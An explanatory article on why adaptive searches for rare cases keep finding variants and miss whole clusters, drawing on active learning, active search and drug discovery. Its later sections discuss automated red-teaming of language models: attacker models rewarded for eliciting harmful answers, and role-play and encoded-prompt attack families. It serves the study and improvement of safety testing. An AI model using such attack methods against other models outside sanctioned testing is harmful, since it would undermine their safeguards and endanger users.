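# Tunnel vision in searches for rare cases: repeated variants and missed clusters

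## What it means for a search to stay near its first finds

Tunnel vision, in a search for rare cases, is the tendency to keep returning items that resemble the first ones found. It arises when checking items takes a lot of time or money, so the searcher uses earlier results to choose what to check next. Chemists encounter it when they screen molecules, lawyers when they look for evidence in company files, and safety teams when they look for harmful output from an AI model. The search often finds many rare items but misses whole groups that look different from the first finds.

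Suppose a company holds 100,000 conversations between a chatbot and its users, and a reviewer has time to read 500 of them. She is looking for conversations in which the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice. There are 400, though she can't know this: 280 state a wrong dose for a child, 80 tell someone to stop a prescribed drug abruptly, and 40 encourage extreme fasting. The 100,000 conversations are the *pool*, and the 500 readings are her *budget*. Each dangerous answer is a *positive*, which she can recognise only by reading it. These proportions are close to those of published tests. For example, Nguyen and Garnett (2023), in *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery*, allowed 500 checks in a pool with 100,000 inactive molecules, where 1% to 3% of the pool were targets.

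### Check, update, choose again

If the reviewer read at random, she would find about two positives. So she starts from positives she already has, say five wrong-dose answers that users complained about, and a program directs the rest of her reading.

The program first turns every conversation into an *embedding*, a list of numbers chosen so that similar conversations lie close together. Positives that resemble one another and lie apart from other positives form a *cluster*. In the example, the dose errors, the stopped drugs and the fasting advice are three clusters. The reviewer then checks a conversation, the program updates its estimates for all the unread ones and chooses the next, and these steps repeat.

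Nguyen and Garnett use a very simple model for the estimates. For an unread item, take its nearest neighbours in the embedding, and let *n* be the number of them already checked and *k* the number that were positive. The estimated chance that the item is positive is

$$p = \frac{\gamma + k}{1 + n}$$

where γ is a prior guess at how common positives are. With γ at 0.004, a conversation in a region nobody has read gets 0.004. A conversation with three read neighbours, all positive, gets 3.004/4, or about 0.75. If the reviewer reads that one and it is positive too, the scores of its own unread neighbours go up.

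A *greedy search* always takes the item with the highest estimated chance of being a hit, or more generally the highest immediate gain, as though each check were the last. *Exploration* means reading one of the conversations with an estimated chance of 0.004 instead of a likely hit, for what it may reveal about its region.

Much of the evidence on tunnel vision comes from active learning, a related practice that aims to train an accurate classifier rather than to find many positives. Active learning usually picks the items the classifier is least sure about. Like the greedy rule, this rule depends on the model's current scores, and neither rule picks items from a region that the model confidently scores as negative.

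### Variants, missed clusters and false completeness

Suppose the reviewer ends with 240 dose errors and nothing else. Her *recall*, the share of all positives in the pool that the search has found, is 60%. Three separate things may still be wrong with this result.

A searcher's many finds may all be *variants*, further examples of a *failure type* she already knew. (A failure type is a set of failures with one underlying cause, or one entry in a stated classification.) In *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores and Their Application to Diverse Experimental Design*, Nguyen and Dieng (2024) describe searches that aim for the highest hit rate as prone to this, because they keep checking regions where they have already found hits. This can happen even when a search isn't strictly greedy. ENS, a leading policy, looks ahead by valuing each check partly by what the remaining budget could find afterwards.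 In a toy problem of Nguyen and Garnett's, with targets at the centre and four corners of a square, ENS still took far too many from the centre, where they were most common and easiest to identify, because its objective was the number of hits.

Whether staying near the first finds is a fault depends on what each positive is worth. If the company must contact every user who received dangerous advice, the 240th dose error matters as much as the first, and the best search is the one that finds the most positives. If it instead wants to know what is wrong with the chatbot, the 240th adds almost nothing. Nguyen and Garnett compared search policies by both standards in a drug-discovery task with nine groups of target molecules. Over 20 runs, ENS found 415 targets on average, and a policy designed to spread its finds across groups found 269. They then scored the same policies by the sum, over groups,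 of the logarithm of one plus the number found, so that the first find in a group adds 0.69 and the hundredth about 0.01. On that scale the spreading policy did better, scoring 23.4 against 13.8 for ENS.

The reviewer's result also misses two clusters. Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen (2007), in *Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints*, call this the *missed cluster effect*. The search settles quickly on the boundary drawn by an early classifier, which is fine when the relevant documents form a single cluster but can miss entire clusters when there are several. They report that about a third of the relevant documents in a collection of Reuters news stories were in missed clusters after 100 rounds.

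Tomanek, Laws and colleagues (2009), in *On Proper Unit Selection in Active Learning*, illustrate the mechanism with three clusters on a line in the order A, B, C, where A and C are relevant and B is not. The classifier starts with examples from A and B only, so it draws its boundary between them. Everything in C lies far on B's side of that boundary, so the classifier labels it irrelevant with high confidence. Because the search selects only cases the classifier is unsure about, it never selects any from C. The reviewer's fasting answers could likewise be far from any dose error and close to much harmless talk about diets.

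A search can have either of these faults without the other. The reviewer might read 240 dose errors and still find cases from both other groups. With a budget of 20, she might collect hardly any near-copies and still miss the fasting answers. Recall doesn't show whether a search missed a group either. A search that found 180 dose errors, 30 stopped drugs and 15 fasting answers would have a recall of 56%, which is lower than 60%, even though it found cases from every group.

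*Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) therefore directly measures how well classifiers recognise the omitted groups. The positives were social media comments expressing hatred of a religious group, about 1.3% of the pool, and in one setting all 50 positives in the starting set targeted Muslims. After 1,000 further labels, a classifier trained on the comments it was least certain about recognised 2% of the test comments aimed at other religions, compared with 55% for one trained on the comments least like those already labelled. In a second collection, made up of news articles, nearly every strategy recovered the omitted topic, so a group missing from the starting set does not always stay missed.

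However, the 2% describes what the final classifier recognised, not what the search had examined. By Silcock and Löwe's counts, the least-certain strategy selected about 27 of the 240 pool comments aimed at other religions, where 1,000 random picks would yield about eight. The search had reached those groups, but the classifier still failed to recognise their other members. Strictly, a missed cluster is one the search never examined, so a low classifier score doesn't establish that a cluster was missed.

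Finally, a reviewer may think she has finished when she hasn't. The best-known case involved lawyers and a keyword system, with no adaptive model. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, studied the defence in a large corporate lawsuit, with just under 40,000 documents on file. The lawyers required at least 75% of the documents relevant to each request. Paralegals ran the searches and revised them until the lawyer stated in writing that he or she was satisfied. Across the 40 requests for which Blair and Maron calculated recall, the searches found an average of 20% of the relevant documents. The lawyers saw only the retrieved documents, 79% of which were relevant, and they could not tell from that high rate how many relevant documents the searches had missed.

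In adaptive searches, the difficulty may go beyond inattention. Schütze, Velipasaoglu and Pedersen (2006), in *Performance Thresholding in Practical Text Classification*, argue from their evidence that there is no general and efficient method for telling which classes an active learner has learned, although they describe situations in which active learning can succeed. A reviewer who knows this may still have 240 variants and two missed clusters, but she can avoid reporting that the chatbot has only a dosing problem.

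### New by what standard

All of this assumes that someone can tell a new kind of find from an old one. An embedding that mainly captures subject matter puts a wrong paracetamol dose in English close to the same wrong dose in Spanish, while one that is sensitive to language puts them far apart. Similarly, a classification by medical error counts them as one failure type, but a classification by the population at risk might count two. Nguyen and Dieng's diversity score, which gives the effective number of distinct items in a set, requires the user to supply a similarity function first. The same set of finds can therefore score as more or less diverse depending on the function chosen.

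Stated classes are easier to work with than clusters because, as Tomanek and colleagues point out, people often know which classes they are looking for, or at least how many, but usually can't list the clusters in advance. Nguyen and Garnett's policy must be given the number of classes at the start, which they concede is unavailable in many applications. The reviewer doesn't have that number either. If she had known about the fasting answers, she could have searched for them by name.

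The rare cases may also form no clusters. *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts* (2020) reports that in one of its collections, texts from the book site Goodreads, the positives were plot spoilers spread almost uniformly through the embedding, probably because a spoiler is specific to its book. In such a pool, finding one positive helps little in locating the next. When the budget rose to 100,000 labels, every selection strategy produced a worse classifier than random sampling did.

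### When the searcher writes the inputs

In *red-teaming*, people or programs try to make a system fail so that its developers can study or repair the failure. Red-teamers follow the same loop of trying something, seeing whether it worked, and using the result to guide the next attempt, but they write new inputs instead of picking them from a pool. The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which the target fails.

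That removes a limit on repetition. The pool in the example holds 280 dose errors, and a greedy search that had gone through them all would have to move elsewhere. A red-teamer with one working attack can keep rewording it until the budget runs out, and every rewording may count as a success. Nobody can calculate the recall of a red-teaming exercise either, because there is no finite list of possible attacks to measure against. However, a red-teamer can try inputs that no user has typed yet, which a search of old conversations would not find.

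Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, followed one such searcher through training. The attacker was a language model that earned a reward of one when its prompt made a second model produce a harmful answer and zero otherwise, with no reward for variety. Tava measured how far apart the attacks written for the same harmful request were in an embedding. After 24 updates, the spread in each of three runs had fallen to between 0.61 and 0.63 of the untrained attacker's, while success against the original target had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. The study doesn't show that the reward caused the narrowing, because it had no comparison group trained with a different reward, and Tava decided when to stop after looking at interim results.

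Without a pool, a red-teamer who wants variety needs something else to compare new attacks with. One option is an *archive*, a store of past finds sorted by behaviour. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) uses a simpler option, rewarding the attacker more for attacks whose embeddings lie far from a fixed set of reference attacks. In one comparison, this slightly reduced success on the kinds of task used in training and somewhat increased it on other kinds. With some settings, training collapsed, and the paper doesn't explain why.

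### What each kind of evidence can show

Nguyen and Garnett prove that no search method that runs in a practical amount of time (polynomial time) can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best achievable result in every pool. Their proof constructs pools in which a small hidden set of items encodes the location of a much larger group of rare cases, so a search that misses the hidden set cannot find the larger group. The proof does not establish how often real pools look like this, and their own policy did well on real data.

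A replay runs a search on a collection that researchers have already labeled, and reveals each label only when the search selects that item. Because the total number of targets is known, researchers can calculate exact recall for each group. Labeling a whole collection is seldom feasible for a truly rare class, however, so researchers often adjust the pool. Silcock and Löwe discarded most of the target articles in the news collection to reduce their share to 1%.

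A replay can serve as an experiment if it changes one thing and holds the rest constant. In Silcock and Löwe's hate-speech runs, the two settings differ only in the starting set, so any difference in outcome is due to it. The overall quality score of the least-certain strategy hardly differed, at 0.05 from a representative start and 0.06 from the lopsided one. Their two news settings also differ in the target class, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the starting set.

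Blair and Maron studied lawyers' searches in a real setting, where the results mattered but there was no answer key, so they had to estimate how many relevant documents the lawyers had missed. For most requests, fewer than 2% of the files were relevant, too few for random samples of the whole database to give a usable estimate. They instead sampled portions that they expected to be rich in relevant material. They did not count relevant documents outside those portions, so their 20% is an upper estimate of recall.

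## Theory: why following the best guess keeps a search in one place

The scoring formula from the chatbot example shows why a greedy search stays where it starts. Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2012) used it in *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* to search a citation network for papers from one conference. The formula scores an item with *n* checked neighbours, *m* of them positive, as (γ + *m*)/(1 + *n*), where γ is the prior rate of positives.

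### One hit can outweigh hundreds of misses

An item in an unexamined region scores just γ, so a greedy search prefers an item near its earlier finds whenever that item scores higher:

$$\frac{\gamma + m}{1 + n} > \gamma \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \gamma + m > \gamma + \gamma n \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n < \frac{m}{\gamma}$$

With γ at 0.001 and one positive neighbour, the search stays in place as long as *n* is below 1,000. Since *n* includes the positive itself, one hit outweighs up to 998 misses and exactly ties with 999. The chatbot reviewer's γ was 0.004, so each hit offsets about 250 checks.

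Actual neighbourhoods are much smaller than that. Garnett and colleagues used the 50 nearest neighbours, so *n* could never exceed 50. At that size, with γ at 0.001, an item with one positive and 49 negative neighbours still scores about 0.02, twenty times the score of an unexamined item. The search therefore stays near known positives until it has checked every item that has one among its neighbours. Garnett and colleagues set γ to 0.1, at which one positive neighbour outweighs only eight negative ones. So the rarer the searcher expects positives to be, the longer a greedy search stays near the ones it has found.

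A single failed check in a new region also cuts the score of the neighbouring items from γ to γ/2, which puts them behind every untouched region. Results in one region don't carry over to another. Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2018) point out in *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* that each check in a nearest-neighbour model can change the estimates for only a very small subset of the other items. They value this because it makes the calculations fast.

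### Two clusters and a hundred checks

Consider an invented pool of 50,000 items, divided into 1,000 regions of 50, where each item's neighbours are the other 49 in its region. Region A holds 15 positives and region B holds 35. The other regions hold none, so the true rate of positives is 0.001, and the searcher has set γ to exactly that. She starts with one known positive, in A, and can afford 100 checks. A typical run looks like this:

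| Checks made | Known positives in A | Score of A's unchecked items | Score of B's items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.29 | 0.001 |
| 24 | 8 | 0.31 | 0.001 |
| 36 | 11 | 0.29 | 0.001 |
| 48 | 14 | 0.28 | 0.001 |
| 49 | 15 | none left | 0.001 |

The order of hits and misses doesn't affect where the search goes, because A's items can never score below 0.02. The search makes 49 checks in A and finds 14 new positives. In B, 70% of the items are positive, more than twice the rate in A, but B's score hasn't changed.

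Once every item in A has been checked, all remaining items tie at a score of 0.001, and the search picks among them at random. Each miss halves the scores of the other items in that region, so the next check goes to an untouched region. The remaining 51 checks reach 51 of the 999 other regions. The search therefore has a 5% chance of reaching B, and a 3.6% chance of both reaching it and finding a positive on the first check there. If the first item checked in B is one of its 15 negatives, the rest of B ranks below every untouched region.

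The greedy rule is only part of the problem here. If the searcher had used all 100 checks on untouched regions, her chance of finding a positive in B would still have been only 7%, and she would have missed the 14 positives in A. Exploration takes many checks when a cluster occupies one region in a thousand and the embedding doesn't indicate which one. The greedy rule does more damage when the first cluster is larger than the budget. If region A had held 500 items instead of 50, she would have used all 100 checks there.

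### Confidence without evidence

In the nearest-neighbour model, an unread region has a low score because the searcher has no information about it. A classifier that draws a boundary can instead classify such a region as negative with high confidence.

Tomanek and colleagues' three clusters on a line show how. Recall that only A and C are relevant, and that the seed set (the labelled examples the search starts from) contains nothing from C. To put invented numbers on it, place A at 1, B at 4 and C at 9. Let the classifier be a standard logistic curve with its boundary at 2.5, halfway between A and B:

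$$P(\text{relevant}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2(x - 2.5)}}$$

This gives A a chance of 0.95, B a chance of 0.05 and C a chance of about two in a million. The classifier was trained on examples from B and none from C, yet its prediction for C is far more confident. This is because its confidence depends on distance from the boundary, not on how many labels are nearby. The steepness of the curve is arbitrary, but any curve that falls from left to right ranks the clusters in the same order.

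A greedy search would therefore reach C last, after all of B. Selecting uncertain items instead would not help, because the model's estimated uncertainty is zero where C lies.

A single example from C in the seed set can prevent this, if the classifier can draw a second boundary between B and C. Without such an example, the search finds C only by chance. Tomanek and colleagues describe a learner that selects a member of an unknown class for labelling because it looks like a doubtful case of a known class, and then quickly finds the rest of the unknown class. This can happen when the unknown class is fairly common or resembles a known one, but is very unlikely when it is extremely rare.

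Labelling larger units also helps. An annotator who labels whole sentences rather than single words also labels whatever else those sentences contain, which Tomanek and colleagues call the co-selection effect. In the same way, if the chatbot reviewer opens a conversation because of a suspected dose error and reads to the end, she may also come across advice to stop a drug.

More labels don't necessarily correct the mistake. Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, give an example with four groups of items on a line. From left to right they are:

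- 45% of the items, all negative
- 5%, all positive
- 5%, negative in the left half and positive in the right half
- 45%, all positive

The classifier must be a single threshold, with everything to its left labeled negative and everything to its right labeled positive. The best threshold lies between the first two groups and misclassifies only the negative half of the third group, an error of 2.5%.

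The learner begins with a few random labels. If it has ten, there is about a 35% chance that all of them come from the two large groups. In that case, its first boundary falls in the third group, which sits in the middle of the line. It then selects the item closest to the boundary for labeling. That item is also in the third group, as is every item it selects later. The boundary settles in the middle of the third group, where it makes no local mistakes, but the whole second group is on the wrong side. The error is 5%, twice the lowest achievable, and it stays there even with infinitely many labels.

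In *Two faces of active learning*, Dasgupta attributes the fault to judging confidence from a single best threshold. The starting labels fit every threshold between the two large groups equally well, but those thresholds disagree about the second group. A learner that considers all of them and requests a label wherever they disagree will not miss that group.

The example is an imperfect model of a search for rare cases. More than half of its items are positive, and the learner gets stuck forever only because the third group never runs out. In a finite pool, it would eventually have to look elsewhere. But Dasgupta and Hsu expect, though they don't prove, that the problem is worse in high dimensions, where there are more places a group could be missed. This would matter for embeddings, which usually have hundreds of dimensions.

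### Searchers that train on their own successes

A searcher that writes its own attempts can narrow its search even when it scores every attempt correctly. Suppose an automated red-teamer starts by writing equal numbers of role-play prompts, which succeed 40% of the time, and encoded prompts, which succeed 30% of the time. After each round, its developers retrain it on the successful attempts, so each type's share of the next round equals its share of the successes.

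Out of 100 attempts, the first round gives 20 successes with role-play and 15 with encoding, so the next round is 57% role-play. Every round multiplies the ratio between the families by 4/3. After ten rounds it is

$$\left(\frac{0.4}{0.3}\right)^{10} \approx 18$$

to one, and role-play makes up about 95% of the attempts. Over the same ten rounds the overall success rate has gone up only from 35% to 39.5%. The red-teamer has nearly abandoned a family that still works 30% of the time for a gain of 4.5 percentage points.

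This illustration depends on four assumptions. The first is that both success rates stay fixed, although a developer who patched the common attack would change them. The others are that retraining reproduces the shares exactly, that only the latest successes enter the training set, and that the red-teamer never turns an attack from one family into an attack from the other.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version for models that developers retrain on selected outputs. When the selector chooses from a very large number of candidates, each round multiplies an output's share by *e^r*, where *r* is its reward, and divides it by the average of *e^r*. Setting *e^r* equal to the success rate gives the calculation above. Selection from small batches changes the shares more slowly. With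 the same weights, choosing between two attempts at a time would produce a ratio of only about 4 to 1 after ten rounds.

They also show that, with very many candidates, *t* rounds of retraining have the same effect as optimising the reward once with a penalty of weight 1/*t* for departing from the starting model. The arithmetic may therefore also apply to attackers trained directly by reward, such as Tava's, although only experiments can show how much their searches narrow.

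In the limit, every family below the highest reward disappears, and families that tie for the highest keep their starting proportions relative to one another. Each round only multiplies existing shares, so a family that the model never wrote at the start stays at zero, however well it would have worked. The theorem therefore assumes that the starting model gives the best outputs some probability. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) makes a similar assumption and reaches the same limit when it leaves out differences between individual selectors.

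Fresh material slows the drift considerably. If half of each round's training examples came from the original even mixture, the shares in the illustration would settle at about 57 to 43 instead of heading for 100 to 0. Ferbach and colleagues prove that with this kind of mixing the model stays within a bounded distance of the reference data. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) describes mixing as only a partial remedy for lost diversity, and proposes alternating between conflicting rewards.

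The calculation so far treats the success rates as exact, so the better family always wins. With few trials, the worse family can win by luck. Suppose the red-teamer tries each family once and from then on uses whichever has the higher observed success rate. There is an 18% chance that role-play fails and encoding succeeds. Role-play's observed rate is then zero and encoding's can never fall back to zero, so the red-teamer never tries role-play again.

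Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model a softer form of following the best guess. Each day a police officer visits one of two districts, with a probability proportional to the incidents already on record there, and any incident the officer observes is added to the record. If the two districts have the same crime rate, the long-run split of visits is random and depends on the starting counts. If each district starts with one incident, every split is equally likely.

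If the rates are 10% and 11%, the share of the officer's visits that go to the second district approaches 100% with probability 1. But a rough calculation from the same model suggests that the number of incidents must grow about 2,000-fold before the ratio between the two records doubles, so over any realistic period early luck would matter much more than the one-point difference. Incidents that residents report themselves weaken the loop but don't remove it. Complaints from chatbot users might do something similar for the reviewer, since they can come from regions she isn't reading.

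### When staying close does no harm

Suppose a chain of neighbours links every positive to the first find. An unchecked item with a positive neighbour scores higher than any item in an unexamined region, provided the neighbourhood is smaller than 1/γ. A greedy search will therefore follow the chain to its end if the budget allows. Items at opposite ends of the chain may look different, so the finds can be quite varied.

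Separate groups are also less of a problem if the representation links them, so that the searcher can learn about one from results in the other. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) work out exactly when such links are enough for greedy search to succeed in bandit problems, where a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. Their central idea is the *decoy*, a false but possible account of the payoffs that makes an inferior option the best one and gives that option's average payoff correctly. A greedy player who believes the decoy keeps choosing that option, and the results keep matching the false account.

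Slivkins and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of possible accounts, the greedy player does well in the long run if there is no decoy. If there is a decoy, a player who has tried each option once has some chance, possibly very small, of staying with the inferior option forever.

Decoys exist almost whenever the player knows only that similar options have similar payoffs. A nearest-neighbour search works from nearly the same information. Greedy play can succeed when circumstances vary enough from round to round and the payoffs follow a simple formula, such as a weighted sum of known features, so that results for some options determine the payoffs of very different ones. The theorem doesn't apply directly to a pool, where a searcher can't check the same item twice. It fits red-teaming better, because a red-teamer can reuse one kind of attack indefinitely.

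A greedy search may also reach other clusters if its budget is much larger than it needs to exhaust the first. In the invented pool, the search used 49 checks on A and would need another 500 on average to reach B by blind picks. The logistic classifier would need a budget that covers nearly the whole pool, because it leaves C until after all of B. No budget is large enough for a red-teamer who can reword one attack without end, because the first cluster never runs out.

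Finally, only the number of hits may matter. Collecting variants is then no loss, and the greedy choice is optimal on the last check because there is no later check to inform. Before the last check, though, a greedy search can still lead to fewer hits on average than another strategy would. Garnett and colleagues show this with three items and two checks. Two of the items are linked, so both are positive or neither is, and the third is independent. Say the linked pair has a 30% chance of being positive and the lone item 40%. The greedy search checks the lone item first and then one of the pair, for an average of 0.70 hits. A searcher who starts with one of the pair, then checks the other if the first is a hit and the lone item if it isn't, averages 0.88.

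They also prove that, for any factor, someone can construct a pool in which looking further ahead finds that many times more positives. The difference was much smaller in their citation network, where 2,198 of 38,079 papers were targets. With 500 checks, the greedy search found 167 targets on average and a search that looked three steps ahead found 187, while random picks would have found about 29. So greedy search can be a reasonable choice in practice when only the number of hits matters. The case for exploring is strongest early on, while enough checks remain to use what it reveals. According to *Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep imitation learning* (2024), the look-ahead policy ENS, which over-sampled the centre in Nguyen and Garnett's toy problem, explores while the budget is large and turns to likely hits as the search progresses.

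## Theory: exploration bonuses, random choice and planning ahead

To leave a known cluster, a searcher must check items that look unpromising, and several rules exist for deciding when. The two-cluster pool is a hard test for all of them because it has 1,000 regions of 50 items and the search can make only 100 checks. The greedy search found all 14 remaining positives in region A but had only a 3.6% chance of finding any of the 35 in region B. The embedding gives no clue to where B is, so under any rule the chance of finding a positive there depends mainly on how many untouched regions the search visits.

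### Bonuses for uncertainty

An upper-confidence rule adds a bonus for uncertainty to each item's estimated chance *p* of being positive. Nguyen and Garnett include this version among their comparison methods:

$$\text{score} = p + \beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

The square root is the standard deviation of a yes-or-no label that is positive with probability *p*, and β sets how much the uncertainty counts. The tested values of β ranged from 0.1 to 10.

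In the two-cluster pool, a search with this bonus still exhausts A first, just as the greedy search did. An item with no checked neighbours has a *p* of 0.001 and a bonus of 0.03β, while a typical unchecked item in A has a *p* of 0.29 and a bonus of 0.45β. A's items score higher on both terms, so no value of β can reverse the order. Even an item with one positive and 49 negative neighbours gets a bonus of 0.14β, more than four times that of an item with no checked neighbours.

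However, √(p(1−p)) measures how unpredictable a label is if *p* is right, not how much evidence supports *p*. It is largest at *p* = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as *p* does. In the example with three clusters on a line, the classifier gave the relevant cluster C a chance of two in a million, so C's bonus is 0.0015β, against 0.21β for the irrelevant cluster B. A very large β makes the rule select the least certain items, which also misses C.

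The bonus does have an effect among likely hits. The score peaks at

$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\beta^2}}\right)$$

which is 0.85 for β = 1 and 0.66 for β = 3. A searcher with β at 3 would pass over a near-certain hit for an item with a two-in-three chance, probably at the edge of a known cluster. This could help where clusters shade into one another. In Nguyen and Garnett's citation and drug-discovery tests, the best β tended to rise with the number of target classes. However, Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Nonmyopic Active Search*, tried a range of weights for the same score and found it no better than a policy that looks two checks ahead.

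Gaussian-process versions measure uncertainty better. A Gaussian process gives each item a predicted value μ and a standard deviation σ, which depends on how close the item is to those already checked. The score is μ + βσ. Far from any checked item, σ keeps its starting value however low μ is, so an unseen cluster keeps its full bonus, βσ.

Suppose σ starts at 0.032 in the two-cluster pool and has shrunk almost to zero in A by the time A's predicted value settles near 0.29. The search then stays in A until A is exhausted, unless β is above about 9. With a higher β, it leaves early, spends the rest of its budget checking untouched regions once each, and misses most of A's positives. The searcher has no finds from B to help her choose β. Jiang and colleagues raise this objection to GP-SELECT, a method in this family with a parameter that must be set by hand. They also consider its regression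 model inappropriate for yes-or-no labels.

### Random choice

A searcher can instead reserve a fixed share of her checks for items drawn at random from the whole pool. These draws ignore the model, so its confident mistakes can't steer them away from a cluster. If a cluster consists entirely of positives and makes up a fraction *f* of the pool, the chance that *n* random checks all miss it is (1 − *f*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of at least one hit she needs

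$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)} \approx \frac{3}{f}$$

A cluster that makes up 0.1% of the pool requires about 3,000 random checks. If only one check in ten is random, the total budget must be about 30,000 checks. Region B also makes up 0.1% of its pool, but 15 of its 50 items are negative, which raises the requirement to about 4,100 random checks.

With a budget of 100, ten random checks have a 0.7% chance of finding a positive in B. They sacrifice little here because the greedy search finishes A with 51 checks left. If A were larger than the budget, the search would find about three fewer positives in A because of the ten checks, and would have only that 0.7% chance of finding B.

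One hit is enough, since B's other items then score 0.5 and the greedy part of the search takes over. Random checks are also useful when they find nothing. If 3,000 of them find no positives outside the known clusters, the searcher can be 95% confident that such positives make up less than about 0.1% of the pool. Checks chosen by a model don't support that inference.

Random choice can also do better than a misdirected rule. In Silcock and Löwe's hate-speech runs with the lopsided start, a classifier trained on random picks recognised 17% of the comments aimed at other religions, compared with 2% for the least-certain strategy. But too much random choice reduces the number of targets found. Jiang and colleagues tested a policy that picks at random for the first half of the budget and greedily for the second. In one set of drug-discovery searches, it found 189 targets on average, while a fully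 greedy search found 289.

*Thompson sampling* makes the amount of randomness depend on the evidence. The searcher keeps a probability distribution for each cluster's hit rate, draws one value from each distribution, and checks an item from the cluster with the highest draw. A cluster with few checks has a wide distribution, so its draw is sometimes the highest.

Suppose each region in the two-cluster pool starts with a Beta(0.001, 0.999) distribution, a standard choice for unknown rates, which here has a mean of 0.001. With 999 untouched regions, the chance that at least one has a higher draw than A is roughly one minus A's draw. So once A's hit rate settles near 30%, about 70% of the checks go to untouched regions. The chance of finding a positive in B rises to about 5%, and the search finds around nine of A's 14 remaining positives instead of all of them.

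Renders (2017), in *Active Search for High Recall*, adapted the method to document searches in which the positives take several forms. His clusters are soft, meaning that a document can belong partly to several. For each cluster *k* the program draws a hit rate θ from a Beta distribution whose two parameters are running counts of hits and misses. Both counts start at 0.5, and old results gradually lose weight because a cluster runs out of positives as the search uses it up. If the draw is below the cluster's average so far, the program uses the average instead. It then picks the document *i* with the highest

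$$\pi_i \sum_k \mu_{ik}\,\theta_k$$

where π is the classifier's estimate that the document is relevant and μ is its degree of membership in cluster *k*. Renders compares the extra early exploration to an insurance premium, which the searcher pays for a more complete result later.

Because the score includes the factor π, the random draws can promote a cluster that the classifier rates somewhat below A, but not one that it rates 300 times lower. After 12 checks in the typical run through the two-cluster pool, A's items score at least 0.29 × 0.27, or about 0.08, while an item in B can't score more than 0.001 even with the luckiest draw. Renders also tried a form of Thompson sampling that treats each document as a separate option. The results were extremely weak, because it explored so much that it often needed more checks than the budget allowed, or more than there were documents.

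### Sampling down a tree

Random checks are more efficient if the searcher spreads them over groups that she can see before any labelling. Dasgupta and Hsu's hierarchical sampling does this in five steps:

1. Cluster the unlabelled items into a tree, from one group containing everything down to single items.
2. Start with the top group, label random items from it, and count each label towards every smaller group that contains the item.
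3. When the labels show that a group's branches are purer than the group itself, replace the group with its branches.
4. Choose the next group with probability proportional to its size times an upper estimate of the share of its items that its majority label gets wrong, and label a random item from it.
5. When the budget runs out, give every item the majority label of its group.

This corrects the failure in the example of four groups on a line, where the learner never looked at the small positive group on the left. The program would keep drawing at random from the branch containing that group, and the positive labels it found would eventually make the branch look mixed. The program makes few further checks of large groups that seem pure, but it never stops checking them entirely.

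They prove a guarantee for the version that chooses groups by size alone. Suppose some division of the tree into *m* groups would mislabel a fraction ε of the items. For any tolerance η that is at least ε, the program's final error is very likely to be at most 3ε + η (with the settings they used) after on the order of *m*/η labels, times a logarithmic factor. They also show that the version in step 4 either samples the unresolved parts of the tree at least half as often as random choice would, or already has an error of about 2ε or less.

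This guarantee limits labelling errors, and missing a rare cluster adds few of them. A program that called everything in the two-cluster pool negative would mislabel 0.1% of the items. The best division into whole regions mislabels 30 items, or 0.06%, and the theorem allows three times that error rate plus η. So the program could miss both clusters without violating the guarantee. With 100 checks it would behave much like random sampling, with about a 7% chance of finding a positive in B and little chance of finding one in A.

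Results are much better when the tree isolates the rare groups near the top. Dasgupta and Hsu applied the method to 43,500 records from a space-shuttle data set with seven classes, the smallest with about six members. Their program needed 880 checks to find at least one example of every class, while random choice needed over 8,000.

### Planning with the remaining budget

The rules so far add exploration through a bonus or a random draw. A planner instead calculates the value of each check, including the later finds it makes possible. In principle, she can do this exactly by working backwards from the last check, where the best choice is the item most likely to be positive. For the check before that, an item's value is its own chance of being positive plus the expected chance of the best remaining item once the first item's label is known. She continues in this way back to the first check.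 However, the number of cases grows as (2*n*)^*ℓ* for *n* items and *ℓ* steps. For 50,000 items, that is ten billion cases for two steps and a million billion for three.

Practical planners therefore look only a few steps ahead. Garnett and colleagues proved that looking further ahead can do better by any factor, and their proof relies on what lies beyond the steps these planners consider. Suppose a pool has 100 clumps of 100 items each. All items in a clump share one label, and each clump has a 1% chance of being positive. The pool also has 100 unconnected items, each with a 1.5% chance. With 100 checks, the greedy search takes the unconnected items and finds 1.5 positives on average. A planner that looks two steps ahead checks one item per clump until it finds a positive, then spends its remaining checks in that clump. It finds about 37 positives on average.

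A planner who looks two steps ahead can be beaten in the same way, because she values a clump of two as much as a clump of 100. She will choose pairs if their chance of being positive is slightly higher. In general, a planner who looks *ℓ* steps ahead can't distinguish a clump of *ℓ* items from a larger one.

The ENS policy of Jiang and colleagues takes the whole remaining budget into account by simplifying what happens after the next check. It assumes that the searcher will choose all her later checks at once, in a single batch. With *r* checks left, the value of checking item *x* is

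$$V(x) = p(x) + \mathbb{E}\left[\text{sum of the } r-1 \text{ highest probabilities once the label of } x \text{ is known}\right]$$

At the start of the two-cluster pool, *r* is 100 and A has 49 unchecked items. Checking an item in A gives an expected total of 24.58 finds, and checking an untouched item gives 24.60. The untouched item is slightly better because A's items can still be checked later. Under the model, the untouched item has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being positive. If it is, the probability for each of its 49 neighbours rises to 0.5, and checks that would otherwise find almost nothing can be used on them.

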